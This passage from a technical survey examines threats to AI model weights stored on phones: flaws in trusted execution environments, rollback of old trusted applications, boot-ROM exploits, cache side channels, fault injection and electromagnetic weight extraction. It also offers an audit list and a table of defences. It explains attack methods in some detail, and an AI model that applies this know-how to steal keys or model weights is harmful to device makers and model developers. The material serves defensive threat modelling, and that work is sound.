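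If the developer forgets to check an input's type, an attacker can send a number where the program expects a memory address. The program then reads or writes at an address the attacker chose. This mistake is called type confusion, and in a program that runs a model it could expose the weights.

For *GlobalConfusion*, Busch, Mao and Payer scanned 14,777 trusted applications from five phone makers. Developers had missed the check in 33 of 131 distinct cases. Nine of these flaws were already public, makers had silently fixed ten more, and 14 were new. The team used one flaw to read a trusted application's memory, which held secret keys, and another to take control of a trusted application.

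One proposed fix is for each trusted application to declare the types it expects when it starts, so that the TEE can reject everything else. Implementing this in OP-TEE took 427 lines of code. Every existing trusted application would need a small update, which seems worthwhile to remove a mistake that developers have repeated for years.

Testing could also catch more of these flaws before phones are sold. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an emulator that runs trusted applications from four TEEs on an ordinary computer, where a testing program can send the applications large numbers of malformed requests. They found 17 new flaws in 11 trusted applications and reproduced 11 of the flaws on real phones. They could not test five of the others on a phone because they had none that would run the affected application.

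The share of trusted applications using GlobalPlatform's interface rose from 19% in 2015 to over 55% in 2025. One testing tool can therefore cover more brands, which helps attackers as well as phone makers.

### Old trusted applications that phones still accept

Fixing a trusted application doesn't stop an attacker from using the flawed version. Phones usually keep these programs as signed files in Android's storage, and the secure world loads them on request. An attacker who controls Android can supply the old file, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the secure world needs a version counter for each program, like the one that secure boot uses for firmware.

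Phone makers have rarely used such counters. For *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer extracted 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images and looked for 37 known flaws. They found 2,582 vulnerable copies, but a raised counter blocked only 22 of them. Even with the latest firmware, 29 of the 51 phone models in the study would still load a vulnerable application. When makers raised a counter to block a flawed application, they did so an average of 99 days after the flaw became public.

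BeanPod, a TEE on some Xiaomi phones, had no version counter in its file format. A Redmi 9A loaded a flawed program that came from another phone's firmware and wasn't in its own. Samsung did better on the Galaxy S21 and S22, where it raised counters regularly, but it told the researchers that the change was too large to bring this protection to the older phones they had reported.

Raising a counter on only some phones can help attackers. Samsung raised it for the Widevine application on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing the firmware could learn which program had a serious flaw and which phones still accepted the flawed version.

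In *Not To Be Trusted* (December 2025), 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp attacked a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi phone with rooted Android. They loaded an old trusted application that had a type-confusion flaw, and a further flaw in BeanPod gave them control at EL3, the highest privilege level. An attacker at that level can read any model that runs in the secure world. A current patch level does not rule out this attack, because the updated phone still accepts the old, vulnerable application.

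### Samsung's faulty key encryption

A phone can also expose its hardware-backed keys through bad encryption. Samsung's phones keep these keys in Android's storage, encrypted by a trusted application with AES-GCM. This method combines each key with a pad, which must never repeat. *Trust Dies in Darkness*, by Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, showed that software in Android could make the pad repeat on the Galaxy S9. An attacker could then import a known key and use it to recover a secret one. Someone with an old AI model could recover a new one in the same way if both were encrypted with the same pad. Samsung added a random value on the S10, S20 and S21 to prevent this, but left in code for an older format without it, which Android could still request. The S20 and S21 were vulnerable even though they had Android StrongBox, because they shared the flawed design. The flaws affected about 100 million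 phones. An attacker needed to run privileged code in Android but did not need to control its kernel.

Shakevsky and colleagues attacked Secure Key Import, Android's method for sending a key from a server to the phone's security hardware. The phone created the key pair in genuine secure hardware and produced a valid attestation certificate, but the attacker then recovered the private key and could decrypt whatever the server sent. A server that wrapped a model's data key for that phone would have exposed it to the attacker, even if the server did everything correctly.

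Samsung fixed the S9 flaw in August 2021 and the newer phones in October 2021, about three months after each report. A key pair created before the fix may already have leaked, so a server should request a new one from an updated phone. The phones had a Common Criteria security certificate, so certification doesn't rule out a basic encryption mistake.

### Breaks in the boot chain

An attacker who controls the boot code doesn't need a flaw in Android. In *Attacking Samsung Galaxy A\* Boot Chain, and Beyond* (2024), Rossi Bellom, Melotti and colleagues combined four flaws on a Galaxy A phone priced at roughly €300. With USB access, they gained control of a boot stage and kept it after a factory reset. They could then read secure-world memory, including Keystore keys.

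The same access could expose a model's decrypted weights while the model ran in the secure world, so a thief wouldn't need its key. The four flaws affected low-end and mid-range Samsung phones, and updates have fixed them all. The team didn't establish whether it could also extract the phone's attestation keys, which would have let an attacker forge statements about other devices.

Software updates cannot fix a flaw in the boot ROM. In 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits such a flaw in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Someone with the phone and a USB cable can run unsigned code at startup, but has to repeat the attack after every restart.

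The Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM, so checkm8 alone doesn't reveal the keys inside it. In 2020 the research team Pangu presented a separate flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM on some of the same chips. A model thief may not need this second flaw, because Core ML's decrypted weights are in ordinary memory, which an attacker can read on a phone jailbroken with checkm8. An app that requires iOS 17 excludes every affected iPhone, though some affected iPads can run iPadOS 17.

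### The MediaTek flaw of March 2026

In March 2026 Ledger Donjon, the laboratory that later broke the RP2350's A4 revision, disclosed a flaw in the boot code of many MediaTek chips. *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the team connected a CMF Phone 1, made by Nothing, to a laptop by USB and broke its basic security within 45 seconds, before Android had started. They obtained the root keys that protect the phone's encrypted storage, then recovered the PIN and decrypted the storage, exposing the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets.

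Mitchell gives the identifier as CVE-2025-20435, but the correct one is CVE-2026-20435. MediaTek's security bulletin (2026) uses that number and describes a logic error in the preloader, an early stage of the boot code, that may let someone read "device unique identifiers". This description understates the flaw, which gave access to the phone's storage keys. MediaTek said it knew of no attacks using any of the flaws in the bulletin.

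MediaTek rates the flaw as medium, while Ledger calls it critical. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) gives it a severity score of 4.6 out of 10, roughly the sum of 3.6 for the damage and 0.9 for how easy the attack is. The ease score is low because the attacker needs the phone, which the formula represents with a factor of 0.2. The factor for an attack over the internet is 0.85, which would raise the total to 7.5, or "high". A model thief who owns the phone already has physical access, so the higher score is a better guide for a model developer.

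The owner also knows the PIN, so the root keys matter more. They decrypt the app's private files, including any data key the app saved there unprotected. Ledger warned that the flaw could also affect other security software that relies on a secret value from MediaTek's boot process. If a phone's TEE uses that value to protect its Keystore keys, the owner could unwrap the model's data key on a computer.

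Early reports linked the flaw to phones that combine MediaTek chips with Trustonic's TEE. Trustonic replied that its TEE was secure on other companies' chips and that MediaTek had fixed the problem without a Trustonic update (MobileSyrup, 2026). MediaTek's bulletin supports Trustonic's account, because it places the error in the preloader and doesn't mention any particular TEE.

If Trustonic is right, MediaTek phones with other TEEs may also be vulnerable. Ledger estimated that the flaw could affect 25% of Android phones, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026). The article doesn't include the calculation, and Ledger sells hardware wallets that compete with wallet apps on phones. MediaTek's list of 35 affected chipsets is more useful to a developer, though MediaTek warns that the list may be incomplete.

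A phone with a separate security processor should resist this kind of attack better. MobileSyrup names Pixels with Google's Tensor chips, iPhones and many Snapdragon phones as examples. Ledger Donjon had also attacked the CMF phone's chip with electromagnetic pulses, so the software fix doesn't protect the phone against every attack by its owner.

### Why patches arrive too late for a model

Several companies have to act before a fix reaches a phone. MediaTek sent its fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026 and published the flaw on 2 March. Each maker had to add the fix to its firmware for every affected model, test it and release it, and then the owner had to install it. Makers do this at different speeds and eventually stop updating old phones. Meanwhile, attackers can study a fix on one phone to find the flaw on others. Cerdeira and colleagues say this method works systematically on Trustonic's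 TEE.

Companies reuse code, so one flaw can affect many products. The preloader error appears in chipsets that MediaTek sells to competing phone makers. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch and colleagues also found 14 trusted applications from MediaTek that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all used. Switching phone brands may therefore leave a developer with the same vulnerable code.

A developer can stop sending keys to vulnerable phones as soon as a flaw becomes public, but phones that received the model earlier still hold the encrypted file and a wrapped data key. An owner can keep such a phone offline, without updates, until someone publishes a flaw that could be used to steal the model.

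A stolen attestation or payment key is much less useful once it is revoked, because the thief needs a server to accept it. Stolen model weights run on the thief's own computer without contacting a server, so patching the flaw can protect only future models.

### An audit list for phones that will hold a model

1. Check the patch level. The server should read all three dates in the attestation certificate, since a recent Android date doesn't prove that the phone maker has fixed its own code. For an affected MediaTek phone, ask the maker which firmware includes patch ALPS10607099 and refuse anything older. After a Keystore fix, require a new key pair.
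2. Check rollback protection. The patch level doesn't show whether old trusted applications still load. Ask the phone maker whether every trusted application has a version counter, including discontinued ones, and how soon it raises the counter after a fix. Ask it to demonstrate on an updated phone that the secure world rejects an old version.
3. Check the age of the chip. Look for published boot-ROM flaws and find out when the maker will stop sending security updates. Don't send a valuable model to a chip with a boot flaw that nobody can patch. For other phones, stop sending new models when the updates end.
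4. Find out which secrets share the TEE. *Spill the TeA* counted 187 distinct trusted applications across Samsung's phones and 106 across Xiaomi's. Get the list for each phone you support, and ask whether the secure kernel limits what each program can do and randomises its memory addresses. If a flaw in the fingerprint or film-playback software could expose the model's private key, keep that key in a secure element. The weights still need separate protection if the model runs in the TEE.

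## Side channels and induced faults on phone chips

Even a secure world with no programming mistakes can leak secrets, because it shares hardware with Android. TrustZone controls which addresses each world can read, but not how long a read takes or how much the chip radiates, and both can reveal secrets through a side channel. Its protection also depends on the processor calculating correctly, which it may not do if someone disturbs the voltage or clock at the right moment.

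### How a shared cache reveals secure-world activity

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. Android and the secure world share this cache. A mark on each entry stops Android from reading the secure world's data, but either world can push out the other's entries when it needs space. According to *TruSpy* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), this design improves speed because the processor doesn't have to empty the cache at every switch between worlds.

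An attacker in the normal world can exploit the competition for space with a method called Prime+Probe:

1. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data.
2. The trusted application runs. If it uses memory that belongs in the same part of the cache, it pushes out some of the attacker's data.
3. The attacker reads the data again and times each read. A slow read means that the trusted application used that part of the cache.

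The attacker learns which addresses the trusted application used but not what was stored there. This is enough to leak a secret if the addresses depend on it. Older AES software looks up values in a table, and in the first round the table position is s = p ⊕ k, where p is a byte of the input and k is a byte of the key. An attacker who knows p and sees which part of the table the software used can work out part of k. With a typical cache, this gives the upper four bits of each key byte, or 64 bits of a 128-bit key, and the attacker can get the rest from later rounds.

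In *TruSense*, a version of the same research, the team recovered a full AES key from the secure world in 2.5 seconds with control of the kernel, and in 14 minutes with an ordinary app that had no special permissions. But the processor was an old single-core design, and the team chose AES code that was already known to leak. The experiment showed that the cache shared by the two worlds leaks, but it did not show that phones' keystores leaked.

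Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2015) brought cache attacks to multi-core phones in *ARMageddon*, again using an app without permissions. Against TrustZone, they could tell whether a trusted application had received a valid signing key, but they did not recover the key. Samsung's Galaxy S6 emptied the cache whenever it entered or left the secure world, yet the attack still worked when they measured repeatedly while the trusted application was running. *MVAM* (2023) cites a more damaging attack by other researchers, who extracted AES-256 keys from Samsung's keystore application.

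### A signing key from Qualcomm's keystore

Ryan (2019), in *Hardware-Backed Heist*, recovered a 256-bit private key from the hardware-backed keystore on a rooted Nexus 5X phone. With control of the kernel, Ryan interrupted the trusted application repeatedly during each signature and checked the cache at every pause. The attack used no flaw that would have let Android read secure memory. The processor's event counters gave cleaner results than timing. Ryan also monitored the branch predictor, which records recent jumps in the code and so reveals which instructions ran.

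The key was for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method. Each signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and uses a fresh secret number k:

s = k⁻¹(m + rx) mod n

Here m is a hash of the message, x is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate x. Qualcomm's code leaked only four bits of k, and only in some signatures, but lattice reduction, a mathematical technique, can combine such fragments. Ryan used 84 signatures at a time, which gave 336 bits of information about a 256-bit key.

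Collecting 12,000 signatures took 14 hours. Only 102 of them gave the necessary four bits, and two of those were wrong. Each random selection of 84 had about a 3% chance of avoiding both errors. The fifth selection produced the key, and the five attempts took about two minutes in total.

Qualcomm told Ryan that 35 chipsets were affected. It had a fix ready by October 2018, seven months after the report, and phone makers then had six months to recertify their software before publication. A software fix was possible because the leak came from how the code handled secret data. Google's Pixel XL used the same algorithm without the leaking branches.

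A stolen ECDSA key can't unwrap a model's data key, but attestation keys are also signing keys, and an owner can make the phone produce thousands of attestation signatures by creating new key pairs. If the code that produces those signatures leaked in the same way, the owner could recover the attestation key and use it to request model keys for a fake device. Ryan's phone had no factory attestation key, so the experiment did not test this.

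### Faults caused by software

Phones save power by lowering the processor's clock speed and voltage when there is little to do. A driver in Android's kernel controls both. In a digital circuit, each signal has to reach the next storage element before the clock ticks:

clock period ≥ time for the slowest signal to arrive + time to store it

A circuit stores the correct value only if its signals settle before the next clock tick. A faster clock leaves less time for this, and a lower voltage slows the signals. If they settle too late, the circuit stores the old value instead of the new one. The secure world runs on the same processor as the main operating system, so a kernel driver that controls clock speed or voltage can cause errors there without reading or writing secure memory.

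Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, demonstrated this on a Nexus 6 by running a processor core far beyond its 2.65 GHz maximum for very short periods. They needed control of the kernel but no equipment, and obtained two results:

- They recovered an AES key from a decryption program they had put in the secure world. It took about 20 attempts to cause a useful error. Comparing the faulty output with the correct one left 3,650 possible keys, which a computer worked out in about 12 minutes.
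- They made the secure world accept a program that they had signed themselves. The fault corrupted the public key during the signature check, and the attack succeeded about once in 65 attempts.

The phone's hardware and software were both working as designed, but nobody had considered that the normal world's power controls could cause errors in the secure world's calculations. VoltJockey, published in 2019, lowered the voltage instead of raising the clock speed, so limiting clock speed alone doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

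Both attacks targeted a processor that is now old. Tang and colleagues thought newer Arm processors might have the same weakness but did not test them. A developer should ask the chip maker whether Android can set clock and voltage combinations outside the tested range, because a compromised kernel could use them to attack any model the secure world decrypts.

### Faults caused with equipment

Attackers who have the phone can disturb its chip directly, as they do with microcontrollers. Two teams attacked the boot ROM in MediaTek's phone and tablet chips this way.

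| | NCC Group, 2020 | Ledger, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | MT8163V, in a popular tablet | Dimensity 7300, a recent 4 nm phone chip |
| Disturbance | A brief drop in the supply voltage | An electromagnetic pulse |
| Access | The opened tablet, with wires attached to the board | The phone's main board, removed from the case |
| Success per attempt | About 20% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Equipment | Less than $400 | Ledger's own open-source tools and laboratory power supplies |
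| Result | The chip runs unsigned boot code | The attacker's code runs at EL3 |

NCC Group's *There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020) describes several days of automated searching for the right timing. After that, restarting the tablet until an attempt worked was enough, and one recorded success came after 11 seconds.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes work on the Dimensity 7300 that took from February to early May 2025. After that, the team could make about one attempt per second. At that speed, a low success rate offers little protection. An attacker needs 100 attempts on average at a success rate of 1%, which takes less than two minutes, and 1,000 attempts at 0.1%, which takes about 17 minutes.

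MediaTek told NCC Group that it planned defences for the boot ROM of a future chip. It told Ledger that electromagnetic attacks were "out of scope" for the Dimensity 7300, because the chip is for consumer products, not finance or specialised security hardware. MediaTek has informed the affected phone makers, but no update can fix the flaw because it is in the boot ROM, unlike the preloader flaw of March 2026.

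Ledger has a commercial interest in such results, but MediaTek did not dispute this one, and a developer with a valuable model can't dismiss it. An attacker running code at EL3 could probably start a modified secure world, let the app fetch its key as usual, and copy the weights once the trusted application had decrypted them. NCC Group says its attack would also allow a modified TrustZone image, but neither team demonstrated stealing a model.

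A secure element might not prevent this theft. It could keep its private key secret but still unwrap the data key if the modified phone falsely reported that it had started normally.

### Stealing the data key

A device owner attacking a model can try to extract the weights or the much shorter data key that decrypts them. Side channels matter most for designs such as TZ-LLM, which keep the data key in the secure world, because in other designs an attacker who controls Android can take the key from the app.

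Decrypting a large model gives an attacker many chances to measure side-channel leakage. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a 4 GB model needs 250 million AES operations with the same data key every time it loads. With AES-GCM, the attacker also knows the input to each operation, because it consists of a nonce and a counter, which are not secret. The TruSense attack needed only 3,000 operations, although the attacker could measure them one at a time.

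The AES instructions in modern Arm processors make decryption faster and remove the cache leak because they don't use lookup tables. They don't necessarily hide the chip's power draw or radiation. A developer who expects attacks with measuring equipment should ask whether the chip's AES hardware has passed tests for those leaks.

### Recovering weights from radiation

Cache attacks are less useful against the weights because, like timing attacks on microcontrollers, they mostly reveal the network's structure. The user's prompt is more at risk, because a language model first looks up each token in a table, at a position that depends on the token.

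A chip's electromagnetic radiation can reveal a model's weights, because it depends on the numbers the chip is processing. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues showed this on microcontrollers in *CSI NN* (2019). Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a graphics processor, in *BarraCUDA* (2023; published at USENIX Security in 2025). They tested two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards, which companies use in cameras and robots.

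A graphics processor multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous total, they can try every plausible value of the weight wⱼ. Each value would produce a different total, and therefore a slightly different pattern of radiation. Over millions of measurements, the pattern predicted for the correct value matches the measured radiation best. The attacker then knows the new total and can move on to the next weight.

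| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Recording the radiation | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Values recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The team recovered well under 1% of the network, EfficientNet-B0, which has millions of weights. Horvath and colleagues say a full extraction was beyond their computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or government. At six minutes per weight, extracting a network with five million weights would take 57 years on one machine or about three weeks on a thousand.

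At five minutes per weight, recovering Llama-3-8B's weights would take 76,000 years on one machine and more than seven years on ten thousand. The real attack could be harder, because each total in the later layers on the Orin Nano depends on four weights. The attacker would have to test 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations unless they could set some of the inputs to zero. Better methods may reduce these times, but a large language model is currently a poor target for this attack.

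A small model on a microcontroller is a much better target. Extracting 300,000 weights at the same five minutes per weight would take less than three years on one machine, or about five weeks on thirty machines. Microcontrollers also do one thing at a time, which makes their radiation easier to interpret than a graphics processor's.

The attack requires the attacker to know the network's structure, practise on an identical board, and remove the target's heatsink to place a probe. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but a developer can't do that when the attacker owns the device. Keeping the software secret doesn't help much either, since the attack worked against NVIDIA's closed-source inference software, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026).

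### Reading unencrypted memory

An attacker could instead copy the weights from main memory, which TrustZone usually leaves unencrypted. Anyone able to record the traffic between the memory and the processor would have exact values for the whole model, not statistical estimates for a few layers. An attacker could also reboot the device and read the data left in memory, because memory chips can keep data for a short time without power. A realm's encrypted memory is meant to stop this reboot attack.

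The difficulty depends on how the maker built the device. Development boards often have memory chips beside the processor, with connections that a laboratory can reach. Many phones stack the memory on top of the processor, which hides the connections and makes the memory harder to remove without damage. Recording up to 34 GB per second also takes expensive equipment. These obstacles protect a cheap model reasonably well, but a developer shouldn't rely on them for one that cost millions of dollars.

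### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it helps to stop | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code, whose steps and addresses don't depend on secrets | Cache and timing attacks on keys | Programmers must identify every secret; doesn't stop power or radiation attacks |
| Emptying the caches between worlds | Measurements after the secure world has finished | Slows both worlds; failed on the Galaxy S6 against measurements during the work |
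| Cache partitioning, which gives each world its own share | Competition for cache space | Less cache for each world, and a limited number of shares |
| Hardware limits on voltage and clock speed | Faults caused by software | Safe limits vary between chips, and makers learn them only after testing |
| Voltage and clock monitors | Many faults caused with equipment | Have to be in the silicon; may miss other kinds of fault |
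| Repeated checks and random delays in boot code | Simple fault attacks | Slower startup; a skilled attacker can still succeed |
| Memory encryption | Reading memory chips and their connections | Extra hardware and delay; doesn't hide the processor's radiation |
| A separate secure element | Cache attacks on its keys, and many physical ones | An extra chip, too small and slow to run the model |

Ryan recommends constant-time code as an effective defence that makers can deliver in an update. Limiting how often an app can use a key also helps, since the attack on Qualcomm's keystore needed thousands of signatures. An app might use a model's unwrapping key only once a day, so a strict limit would hardly affect honest users.

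Hardware limits on power management are harder to introduce because, as Tang and colleagues point out, phone makers use the same voltage regulator with several processors, each with its own safe range. Giving the secure world separate regulators would add cost and require power-management code in the secure world.

Memory encryption that also detects tampering could noticeably slow a language model. If the chip has to read an 8-byte tag with every 64 bytes of data, memory traffic rises by 12.5%, and a model limited by memory speed generates about 11% fewer tokens per second. Encryption without tags avoids that extra traffic and still hides the weights.

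Horvath and colleagues suggest defending against BarraCUDA with metal shielding, added noise, changes to the order of multiplications, and masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation. A device's owner can remove a shield. Masking is harder to undo, but it slows the model, which may rule it out for a camera or robot that has to respond immediately.

### Is it fair to leave these attacks out?

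The papers on TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD exclude side channels and physical attacks, partly because researchers can't change a finished chip, and any other design on that chip would have the same weakness. The exclusion also lets researchers compare memory management and speed without first solving every hardware problem.

However, the exclusion also covers attacks that need no physical access. Ryan's attack and the one by Tang's team needed only control of the kernel, which these papers already assume the attacker can get. Software side channels and faults therefore belong in the threat model even when the attacker is malware. A design can counter some of them by using constant-time cryptography and keeping Android from setting unsafe voltages.

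When the phone's owner is the attacker, a developer can reasonably ignore only some physical attacks. Recovering a large language model from the chip's electromagnetic radiation would take so long that a developer can accept the risk for now. But Ledger's boot ROM attack, once prepared, takes minutes on a phone that anyone can buy. A developer with a valuable model should not send it to phones with that chip, and should ask for fault-injection test results for other chips, because the lack of a published attack may only mean that nobody has tried.
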